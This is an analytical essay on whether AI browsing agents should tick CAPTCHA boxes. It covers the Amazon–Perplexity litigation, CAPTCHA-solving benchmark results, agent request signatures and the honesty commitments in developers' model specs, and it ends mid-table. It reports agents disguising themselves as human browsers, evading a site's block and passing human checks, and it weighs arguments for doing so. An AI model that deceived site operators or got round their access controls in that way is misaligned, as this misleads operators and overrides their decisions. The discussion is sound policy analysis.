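Perplexity made this argument after Amazon sued it in November 2025 over Comet's shopping on Amazon.com. It said Amazon did not believe in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant", the trade publication CX Dive reported. According to JOLT Digest, an online law publication from Harvard, Perplexity views Comet as the user's authorized representative. Another JOLT Digest article proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task has that user's access rights, unless the platform shows that a particular visit served the agent's provider instead.

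These arguments are about access to a site, not CAPTCHAs. They justify proceeding only if the right to use a site includes the right to have software complete its checks. The first right doesn't automatically include the second. For example, a bank's customers are entitled to their money, but the bank still decides how to identify whoever comes to withdraw it.

A better argument is that CAPTCHAs are meant mainly to stop abuse that is profitable only in bulk, and one customer making a booking is not doing that. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *HLL* that a website may show a CAPTCHA before a login or checkout because the traffic resembles a crawler's. On this view, the campsite's software has misidentified a customer as a crawler, and ticking the box corrects the error and gives the owner a paid booking.

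Defenders also say that an assistant that stops at every check is of little use. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a user's booking, requests the invoice and meets a verification check before it can save the file. If the agent gives up there, it has saved the user very little work.

This matters much less when the user is available to take over or confirm. The case for proceeding is therefore clearest when the agent is running unattended, such as when it is searching for a cancelled pitch at three in the morning. Even then, the user could give permission before going to bed, although OpenAI's guidance for developers does not allow advance permission for CAPTCHAs.

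### Products that offer it as a feature

Some companies advertise challenge-solving. Browser Use and Skyvern, which make browsing agents, document it for their hosted services, where the agent runs on the company's machines. Several browser hosts, including Steel, sell it as an option.

With an option like Steel's, the developer decides whether the challenge gets completed, and the person the agent is working for may never learn that the site showed one. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether the model or the service hosting the browser completed it, as with a public demonstration of Gemini on Browserbase.

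This arrangement is hard to justify on the grounds that the agent is acting for the user. Someone who asks an agent to book a campsite has not obviously asked a company they have never heard of to complete the campsite's security check.

Specialist services also sell CAPTCHA solving without an agent. The seven that Ousat and colleagues tested charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand challenges. They had a perfect record on visible challenges but averaged only 23% on reCAPTCHA v3, which runs in the background. If the hosts' options have similar limits, a background check may stop an agent even when its developer has paid for CAPTCHA solving.

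### Passing challenges as a test of standing in for people

HLL ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification") is a June 2026 benchmark by Song and colleagues that uses CAPTCHAs to test whether agents can substitute for people. Earlier agent benchmarks often filtered CAPTCHAs out or treated them as incidental obstacles. The researchers argue that this omits the step at which real services "decide who is allowed to proceed".

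The benchmark has ten kinds of CAPTCHA on simulated web pages. Some require transcribing distorted text, and others require sliding a piece into place, picking icons in order or restoring scrambled tiles. Each of eight models operated the pages step by step until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or moves.

The researchers then made the tasks more realistic. They surrounded the CAPTCHA with irrelevant or misleading page content, and separately made the puzzles harder. In a further version, a correct answer counted only if the agent's recorded actions were consistent with a genuine attempt at the puzzle. The three models with the highest scores on plain pages did as follows:

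| Model | Plain pages | Cluttered pages | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The last two columns cover only five and eight of the ten kinds, respectively. On the same eight kinds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% when only the answer counted, so it usually got the answer right but acted in a way that the check rejected. The other five models scored between 9.4% and 58.2% on plain pages. The researchers concluded that agents could not yet reliably stand in for people on protected sites.

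That conclusion was soon out of date. In October 2026, Song, Peng and colleagues reported results on nine kinds of HLL task with the agents' actions checked. Using new software to coordinate the agent's steps, GPT-5.5 scored 80.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 75.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 45.0% in June on a slightly different set of tasks, so much of its gain probably came from the software around the model. With an older framework, GPT-5.5 still scored 66.7%. Neither paper tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. A site operator should not count on any of these puzzles staying hard for AI.

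The results don't show that live sites would admit the agents, because HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection that such sites use. They also can't show that an agent ought to proceed. The HLL paper calls the CAPTCHA "a defense explicitly designed to separate humans from bots". When an agent passes, that defence has failed, and we still don't know whether the operator would accept the agent in place of the customer.

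The scoring also favours proceeding. An agent that refuses never submits a correct answer, so HLL counts it as a failure, and the test includes no user who could take over the challenge. A developer who trained an agent to do well on HLL would be training it not to refuse or hand back control.

### An operator who never agreed

A user can give an agent permission to act, but the site operator is not party to that agreement. Amazon raised this objection in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which depend on restaurants in the same way.

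Defenders of agents reply that a website operator may refuse them for business reasons that have little to do with abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in a court filing that companies were trying to limit tools that might not serve their interests. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, warned against giving companies "veto power" over how the public uses publicly available information on their websites.

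Amazon's complaints about Muse partly support this. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages, but also that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

A shop may choose whom it deals with for commercial reasons, so the EFF's point doesn't answer the objection. Whether the operator has made its wishes known matters more. Amazon made its objection clear to Meta and to Muse's users: it asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and after Meta declined, customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent".

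The case for proceeding is much more plausible with the campsite, whose owner has installed a standard CAPTCHA and may never have thought about agents. It would be better still if the agent told the site that it was an agent, since the owner could then object.

### One errand or ten thousand

When an agent ticks the box, the site operator can't tell whether it is booking one pitch or opening the first of 10,000 fake accounts. Operators have reason to suspect abuse. Ousat and colleagues cite a seven-month study in which 57% of the bots observed were plainly malicious. They also cite an analysis of 22 credential-stuffing groups, in which 65% of attacks used CAPTCHA-solving services along with proxies that route traffic through home internet connections.

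Someone who thinks agents should proceed can answer that a CAPTCHA no longer separates the two cases. At the prices above, solving 10,000 challenges costs between $1 and $50. Anyone planning abuse on that scale can already pay that, so an agent that completes one challenge for a camper adds almost nothing to the problem.

This is a good answer about serious attackers, but it is weaker for casual abuse, such as voting fifty times in an online poll, by people who would never look for a solver service. If a popular assistant completes any challenge for anyone who asks, those people get the same ability with no extra effort.

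The agent's developer is better placed than the site to distinguish ordinary use from bulk abuse. A campsite's booking site receives only one completed challenge, while the developer could count how many challenges each user's agent has completed across every site. A limit of, say, five a day would hardly affect someone booking a holiday but would make the agent useless for opening accounts in bulk, unless the user also opened many accounts with the developer. Companies that rent out browsers for large automated jobs have less reason to set such a limit, because their customers want volume.

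The harm also depends on what the visitor can do after the challenge. Each campsite booking costs money, so payment limits abuse even if the CAPTCHA does nothing. In the online poll, the challenge may be the only thing preventing one person from voting fifty times. A developer who wants to let an agent complete CAPTCHAs could start with purchases and have the agent leave those on polls and free sign-ups to the user.

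### Legal limits in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered for the first time how the law applies to browsing agents. Before Perplexity released its browsing agent, Comet, Amazon had told the company that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity then declined to label Comet's traffic so that Amazon could identify and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

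In March 2026 a district court in California sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found Amazon had not authorized Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, vacated that order on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity.

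The appeals court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers analysed screenshots and returned instructions, but only the user's own browser contacted Amazon. The court reached the same result under California's computer-access law.

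This supports the argument that an agent acts for its user, but it does not settle whether an agent may complete a challenge. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization.

In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had shared their logins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule from that case as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access despite the users' consent. The 2026 court distinguished *Power Ventures* on its facts and did not overrule it.

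The ruling is least reassuring for companies that sell challenge-solving. Comet won because it ran in a browser on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may be different for a hosted service, where the company's own machines contact the website. They also caution developers against reading the decision as blanket permission to get around access restrictions.

An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), directly involved a CAPTCHA. RMG supplied software that got past the CAPTCHA on Ticketmaster's site, and ticket brokers used it to buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, including a copyright-law ban on circumventing access controls. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks whether the 2026 court's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with a claim only against the brokers. He also says Amazon might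 still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

Contract is the most obvious of those grounds. The Ninth Circuit added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking such terms can be expensive even when the CFAA doesn't apply. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not access "without authorization", but on remand the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon has since turned to contract law in both of its disputes, blocking Muse under its Conditions of Use and filing an amended complaint against Perplexity.

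None of these rulings binds courts in other countries, and the Ninth Circuit's do not bind federal courts elsewhere in the United States.

Amazon's terms are an agreement with its customers, as Amazon told Muse's users in a popup. If the agent is merely the user's tool, the user may be the one who breaks a site's terms when the agent completes a challenge. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users, and the 2026 decision leaves that open. An agent that proceeds without asking could expose its user to a claim over a step the user never knew about. If it asks first and explains the risk, the user can at least decide whether the booking is worth that risk.

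## Telling the site that the visitor is an agent

An agent that reaches a CAPTCHA has to act without knowing whether the site's operator objects to agents. If the agent identifies itself, the operator can decide what to allow. A campsite's owner, for example, could let the agent book a pitch, or let it check availability but require a person to make the payment.

A bot can already identify itself by putting its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to name itself and the operating system. But anyone can copy the string, so a scraper can pose as a reputable agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests cryptographically, which is much harder to fake. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their scheme is known as Web Bot Auth.

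### How an agent signature works

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in the summer of 2025. The blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, sent the agent to a page on his own site that logged what each visitor's browser transmitted. At first the agent seemed to be hiding. Its user-agent string described Chrome on a Mac, although another line in the same request gave the operating system as Linux. Then Willison noticed a signature, which works as follows:

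1. OpenAI creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. The public key can only check them.
2. OpenAI publishes the public key at a fixed address on ChatGPT's own domain.
3. When the agent requests a page, it signs the main details of the request: the site's domain, the page's path, the type of request and the name of ChatGPT's domain. It adds an expiry time, which was one hour later in Willison's log, and a random value that helps a site spot a copied signature.
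4. The site fetches the public key from ChatGPT's domain and checks the signature against the request. A forger without the private key can't make one that passes.
5. The site decides how to treat the visitor.

Willison called this a "rock-solid way" to identify the agent's traffic, but it works only on sites that check the signature. To any other site, the agent looks like a person using Chrome on a Mac. This can be innocent, because an agent built on Chrome's software may need to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly. But the campsite's owner has probably never heard of agent signatures, and learns nothing from one unless a service in front of the site, such as Cloudflare, checks it.

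Under the proposal, a site can also request a signature by answering an unsigned visitor with an error message, after which the agent can sign and try again. The site's operator could do this before using a CAPTCHA, at least for agents willing to identify themselves.

The scheme suits agents that run on their provider's machines, as ChatGPT agent does. It is harder to use with agents that run in the user's browser, such as Comet or Claude in Chrome. The provider would have to either put a signing key on every user's computer, where someone could extract it, or sign each request remotely.

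Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard, although the general method for signing web requests became one in February 2024. Meunier and Major submitted their text as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on 28 December 2026 unless they renew it.

### What a signed agent can expect

Meunier and Major leave each site to decide whether to admit an agent with a valid signature. They advise sites to distinguish between valid signatures, invalid ones, and ones the site could not check, perhaps because the key was unavailable. When a site cannot check a signature, they recommend treating that as one signal among several, so the agent may face the same challenges as any unknown bot.

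Google's Fraud Defense lets each site operator decide how to treat agents. According to Cooley, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site. An agent that complied could compare prices but could not log in to buy anything.

Cloudflare treated ChatGPT agent inconsistently in early 2026. Fayolle and colleagues found that the agent sent its signature but Cloudflare's Turnstile never finished verifying the agent, although the same agent had ticked a Turnstile box and moved on in July 2025. It did get into a separate test site that used other Cloudflare defences, including one meant to block AI crawlers. The researchers suspect that something in the agent's request headers caused the delay at Turnstile. They did not establish whether the signature helped or hurt, but it was not enough to get the agent past Turnstile.

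### Tokens that vouch for a person

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a different approach, a protocol called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the e-commerce company Shopify (TechSpot, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive had said earlier that month that bots made up about 56% of internet traffic.

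A site that has good reason to believe a visitor is a real person would issue anonymous tokens to that person's browser. A shop where someone has had an account for years might be able to do this. The browser could then present a token to another site as evidence that a person is present, or that an agent is acting for one. The second site would not learn who the person is or which site had issued the token.

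PACT would suit the campsite's owner better than a CAPTCHA does, because the owner wants a real customer and may not care whether that customer or an agent fills in the form. The operator of an online poll wants one vote per person, so PACT would help there only if it limited how many tokens one person could use in the poll.

The partners plan to submit PACT for standardisation, but TechSpot notes that it is unclear what "strong knowledge of personhood" will mean in practice, especially when a token can also cover software. One proposed use is for agents that run in the user's browser under the user's supervision, where agent signatures are hardest to apply.

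An agent signature, a PACT token and a background check each give the site a different piece of information:

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent signature | The request came from a named provider's agent | Whether a user asked for it |
| PACT token (planned) | A person is present, or an agent is acting for one | Who the person is |
| Background check, such as Turnstile | The browser seems genuine and its behaviour does not look abusive | Who or what is operating it |

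Only a PACT token would address whether the agent is acting for a person. To prevent tracking, the Web Bot Auth draft forbids tying a signing key to an individual, so a site can learn that ChatGPT agent is visiting but not who it is acting for. An agent and its browser host can both sign a request, but Meunier and Major stress that even two signatures do not "express authorization, delegation, or consent".

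None of these signals proves that the visitor's purpose is harmless, since a real person can send a well-known agent to open fake accounts. But the operator can use a signature to identify which company to complain to.

### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity began as a dispute about disclosure. Perplexity's Comet browser could shop in a customer's Amazon account, and its traffic looked to Amazon like a person using Chrome. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon said that Perplexity had "purposely configured" Comet not to identify the agent's activities. Amazon also said that the agent put customers' data at risk and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

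According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges in its complaint that it put up a barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

Perplexity's main answer is that there is nothing special to disclose. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Comet acts no differently from a person who visits the store with a web browser. Perplexity also argues that Amazon's motive is to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

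Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Amazon's position that failing to disclose the agent violated a federal statute. Perplexity said Amazon was seeking an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress aimed at the digital equivalent of breaking and entering.

Perplexity has kept its access so far. The district court's order of 9 March 2026 never took effect because the appeals court paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court vacated the order in August. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place.

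Amazon filed its amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling was based on the finding that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, had contacted Amazon.

No court has yet decided whether Comet must identify itself. Amazon's identification rule is in its terms of service, so the dispute over disclosure has been mainly about contract since the August ruling.

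Perplexity's comparison of Comet with an ordinary browser is a stronger argument for allowing Comet access than against disclosing that it is an agent. If Comet is simply a customer's tool, labelling it would do Perplexity little harm unless Amazon used the label to block Comet. Amazon had already said that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, so Perplexity probably objects to the label because a block would follow.

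### Being recognised is different from disclosing

A developer might argue that agents don't need to disclose themselves because sites can recognise them anyway. A 2026 study by Fayolle and colleagues gives this some support. They sent six agents, several older automation tools and human visitors to test sites between 28 January and 24 February, and recorded 1,383 usable visits. Every agent left technical traces that distinguished it from the human visitors and from the other agents.

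The researchers collected three kinds of trace: the visitor's network address, how its software set up an encrypted connection, and browser characteristics such as screen size. They then trained a program to identify the visitor from these traces.

| Traces used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Browser characteristics | 93.1% |
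| All three | 99.3% |

Agents in a provider's cloud were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT agent, for example, always reported the same screen size, which no other visitor in the study had. Agents on the user's own computer were harder to recognise because they use the user's connection and often their browser. "Stealth" modes, which some products advertise as protection from detection, often made agents easier to spot.

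Accuracy on a live site would probably be lower than 99.3%. The human visits all came from two Linux laptops running Chrome or Firefox, so the program was not tested on phones, old computers or the software that disabled people use to browse. Even at 99.3%, a site with 100,000 visits a day would misidentify about 700 of them. In some of those cases the site would only mistake one bot for another, but in others it could turn away customers.

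More importantly, a site has to work to recognize an agent if the developer doesn't disclose it. The campsite's owner is unlikely to collect browser traces and train a program to interpret them. An operator who does may have to start again after an agent is updated, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during their four-month study. If Amazon's complaint is accurate, its barrier against Comet worked for less than a day, whereas a label would have lasted for as long as Perplexity chose to send it.

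If an agent's traffic imitates a person's, its developer has tried to mislead the site, even if the site detects the agent and protects itself. Similarly, someone who signs in at a reception desk under a false name has still lied if the receptionist recognises him.

The AI Agent Index found such imitation in agents other than Comet. There are no established standards for agents on the web, so each developer decides whether its agent discloses that it is one.

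### If sites simply block declared agents

A developer whose agent identifies itself risks having its users shut out of sites. An agent that follows Amazon's terms can't complete a purchase, while Comet, which didn't identify itself, could. ChatGPT agent identified itself and stalled at Turnstile, while some agents that sent no signature got through. A developer who looked only at these cases would conclude that agents get further by hiding what they are.

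When a site blocks a declared agent, the user bears much of the inconvenience, but also finds out at once that the site does not accept agents and can book by hand or go elsewhere. The site's operator gets to decide whether to let agents in, a choice it would not have had if the agent had not declared itself.

When an agent discloses what it is, the site can also use milder measures than blocking it. Meunier and Major want sites to be able to monitor and limit traffic from each agent's provider. For example, the campsite could cap the number of pages a signed agent reads in an hour, which a CAPTCHA at the entrance cannot do.

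A provider uses the same key for all its customers. If one person uses ChatGPT agent to scrape the campsite's prices and the owner blocks the key, every other camper who uses that agent is shut out too. Providers that want sites to trust their signatures will therefore have to police their own users.

Whether honest agents lose out in the long run depends on how sites treat undeclared ones. If undeclared agents keep getting in, developers have little commercial reason to sign. Detection of the kind that Fayolle and colleagues tested can't replace disclosure, but if sites use it to treat undeclared agents worse than declared ones, signing becomes the better choice.

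### Who decides which agents are welcome

Another objection is that these schemes give a few companies control over who may browse. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Cloudflare sells tools that block bots, one of its employees co-wrote the signature proposal, and it is developing PACT with the makers of three major browsers. A small developer whose agent Cloudflare distrusts could lose access to much of the web.

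Any developer can publish a key for signing its agent's requests on its own domain without asking permission. But a site learns very little from a valid signature by an unknown company, and the proposal lets sites ignore keys they don't recognise. Most site operators will probably rely on someone else's list of trusted agents. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a public list would raise the problem of who governs it.

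PACT could concentrate power further, since someone has to decide which sites may vouch for people. Its designers say it should not exclude particular devices or browsers, but TechSpot points out that the criteria could make some browsers less likely to receive a token.

Large sites can also use identification to protect their own business. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, and the judge who wrote the August opinion said a ban on Comet "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

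Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, sees no easy answer. Sites need the power to refuse visitors so they can block attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. If every site could set its own enforceable conditions, people might face legal trouble for making an ordinary visit without checking them first.

This is a serious argument for limiting what dominant sites and gatekeepers may do with an agent's identity, but a much weaker one for concealing it. When agents hide their identity, sites have a reason to collect more data about every visitor's browser, including people's, and the companies best equipped to do that are the same large gatekeepers. The argument also barely applies to the campsite's owner, who controls one small site and has no rival agent to promote.

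### A signed agent at the "I am human" box

Suppose the campsite agent signs every request and still meets a box labelled "I am human". The signature covers technical details, such as the site's domain and the page's path, but not the meaning of a tick in the box. If the agent ticks it, the agent tells the site that the visitor is a person, while the signed request identifies the visitor as ChatGPT agent.

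The tick is false even when the agent signs its request, but the signature makes it less deceptive for sites that check the signature. If the same system reads both, a defender of the agent could plausibly argue that the tick deceives nobody, because the request also contains the true answer. Often, though, different systems read them. Cloudflare might check the signature at the edge of the site while a separate CAPTCHA service records that a human has passed, and the operator may see only the second result.

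Site operators can provide the best remedy. A site that accepts signed agents can let them through without the checkbox, and a site that needs a person can use a check designed to involve one, such as the QR code task in Google's Fraud Defense. Web Bot Auth would also let an agent sign a statement of its purpose, such as booking one pitch for one customer, but sites would first have to agree on how to interpret these statements.

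Until then, a signed agent that meets the box still has to choose between handing control back to the user, asking for confirmation, refusing and proceeding. Handing back fits best with the signature, because a person answers the question about being human and the signature shows that an agent is doing the rest. But when the user takes over a remote browser, the browser presumably keeps signing requests, so the site's operator cannot tell whether the user or the agent ticked the box.

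## Which choice fits the developers' honesty commitments

A signed agent that reaches a "Verify you are human" box still has to decide whether it can honestly tick it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both include honesty. Handing back control fits these descriptions best. Ticking the box is harder to reconcile with them, though OpenAI's description leaves more room for it than one might expect.

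### What OpenAI has promised

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Ticking a verification box is something the model does, so this value covers at least what the model tells the user about it. The summary leaves open whether the model must also be truthful to anyone else.

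A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had stated explicitly, in the version of the Spec dated 27 October 2025, that the model should by default not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". A site operator is a third party. The same passage describes two ways of misleading: making intentionally untrue statements, and deliberately withholding information, but only if it "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Under that wording, falsely ticking the box could count as lying to the campsite's owner, but not mentioning that the visitor is an agent probably would not.

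OpenAI has since revised the Spec, so the 2025 wording is evidence of how the company thinks about third parties but may not be the current rule. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, with the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users basically unchanged.

The Spec is addressed to OpenAI's models, which are trained to follow it, but a few passages also bind the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI commits to not letting customisation in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, override any principle above the Spec's lowest level of authority. In 2025 the rule against lying was above that level. Mowshowitz reports that this group of commitments did not change in 2026. The commitment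 on customisation should stop OpenAI from quietly tuning ChatGPT to mislead websites, but presumably doesn't stop a user from explicitly instructing the model to do so.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The 2025 version of the Spec contained the same admission.

OpenAI set a separate rule for users when it launched Operator on 23 January 2025. It told them not to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", for example by "falsely representing to others the extent to which they are engaging with an agent". The rule doesn't limit who the "others" are, so they plausibly include site operators. OpenAI has since retired Operator, but it presented the rule as an explanation of usage policies that applied to all its services.

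### What Anthropic and Google have promised

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe it as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, with "a crucial role" in training. Like the Spec, it is aimed at the model. An outside reader's notes, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, list its honesty standards as being truthful, calibrated (no more confident than the evidence allows), non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice", which roughly means dodging a clear answer to avoid trouble.

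That list doesn't specify an audience, but the kind of document it comes from suggests a wide one. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule can easily be limited to certain people, but we wouldn't call someone honest who told the truth only to paying customers, so honesty as a character trait probably covers site operators too. In practice, Anthropic's product rule against "bypassing captchas" in Claude in Chrome is a more definite guide than any argument from character.

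Google's CAPTCHA guidance for agent developers covers permission and prohibited uses. It binds developers through Google's terms and protects third parties only indirectly. A developer could get every confirmation Google requires and still leave a site operator with a false belief, as Google Cloud's sample code would.

### Four duties at the same box

A CAPTCHA raises three duties of honesty, along with a fourth duty that people often mistake for one.

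The first is to make no false statement. Someone can break it without speaking, for instance by signing a form that contains something untrue.

The second is to create no false impression, which an agent can break without stating anything. For example, a shopper who puts on a staff fleece to get into the stockroom misleads everyone who sees it.

The third is to tell the user truthfully what was done. The agent owes this to a different person, and can do it while breaking the first two. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to be forthright about their actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", and to put the key points first when the details are long. Many users would be surprised to learn that software had passed a human check in their name, so a line deep in an activity log is not enough. In the same text, OpenAI also required a model that had acted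 against its instructions to stop at once and alert a person. An agent that realises it has ticked a box it was supposed to leave alone should therefore tell the user before it goes on to payment.

The fourth duty is to respect the site's rule about who may enter or what software may do there. This isn't a duty of honesty, because an agent can break such a rule without deceiving anyone, for instance by announcing itself to Amazon and then shopping there against Amazon's wishes. An agent can also lie without breaking any rule about entry, as it would if it claimed to be human on a site that welcomes agents.

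People confuse rule-breaking with deception because an agent at a CAPTCHA usually does both with one click, breaking the rule by passing for a person. Everyday words such as "cheat" and "bypass" also obscure the difference.

The distinction matters because an argument that settles one duty may not settle the other. The owner of an electricity account has a good claim to download the bills, and Perplexity may be right that Amazon wants agents out for commercial reasons. Both arguments affect how much weight a site's rule deserves, but neither would make a false statement true. Conversely, a user who ticks the box in person has told the truth but may still be breaking terms of service that ban automated access.

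In its own texts, OpenAI separates honesty from following norms and rules. The October 2026 Spec puts following relevant social and professional norms under care, and truthfulness under honesty and transparency, according to Newsroom America. The launch rules for Operator also forbade users from bypassing rate limits and other protective measures in OpenAI's services, though a user could do that without deceiving anyone.

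### Two readings of the click

Whether an agent makes a false statement at all depends on what a click on the box means.

On one reading, an agent that ticks "I'm not a robot" is claiming to be human. The sentence is in the first person, and whoever ticks the box adopts it, just as a customer who ticks "I am over 18" claims to be an adult. The site operator wanted to know whether a person was operating the page, and the agent has given a false answer, even if ticking was easy and its task was harmless.

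On the other reading, the click only operates a control, like pressing a lift button. It starts the real test, which checks the browser and the session. If an agent then passes, the result is wrong, but nobody has lied.

Whether ticking a box or solving a puzzle counts as claiming to be human depends partly on the wording on the page. Ticking reCAPTCHA's "I'm not a robot" box is easy to read as a claim. "Verify you are human" is an instruction, and ticking it could mean no more than "go ahead and check". A grid of photographs with traffic lights contains no statement about the visitor. A developer who argued that completing a CAPTCHA makes no claim would have a fairly good case for the grid and a poor one for the reCAPTCHA checkbox.

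OpenAI's 2025 text offers some support for the second reading. In one of its examples, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI comments that supplying them isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". Site operators know that bots can click boxes, so perhaps they have no such expectation either. But unlike the satirist, the campsite's owner didn't ask for a false answer and doesn't know that it is false.

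Another remark in the same text points towards the first reading. OpenAI wrote that the model may answer "how are you?" naturally where there is no likelihood of confusing the user into thinking that it is human, but that it may not tell white lies. OpenAI had conversations in mind, but the test also applies fairly well to verification boxes. An agent that successfully clicks one is likely to be mistaken for a human. Because booking one pitch is harmless, the false tick is a white lie, which the rule still forbids.

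The "I'm not a robot" check concerns who is operating the page at that moment, so having a human user doesn't make an agent's answer true. Someone who accepts the first reading could still argue that the "I" is the user, who is human and acting through a tool. This argument has some force after the Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool. But an attendance sheet is wrong if a student sends a friend to sign it, even though the student is a real person and may have approved the signature.

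### The campsite booking, five ways

When OpenAI launched Operator, it suggested booking a campsite as one use for the agent. Suppose the agent meets a "Verify you are human" box just before payment. The site's owner has installed a standard CAPTCHA and has never mentioned agents.

| Response | What the site operator will believe | What the user will believe | No false statement | No false impression | Truthful report to the user | Site's rule |
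|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing back | A person completed the check (true) | "I ticked the box myself" (true) | Met | Met for one booking; in doubt for heavy use | Met | Met, unless the site bars agents altogether |
| Confirmation | A person completed the check (false) | The agent ticked it with my permission (true) | In doubt: depends on the reading | Broken | Met | In doubt |
| Refusing | A visitor left before paying (true) | The agent chose to stop (true, if it gives that reason) | Met | Met | Met if the agent gives the real reason | Met |
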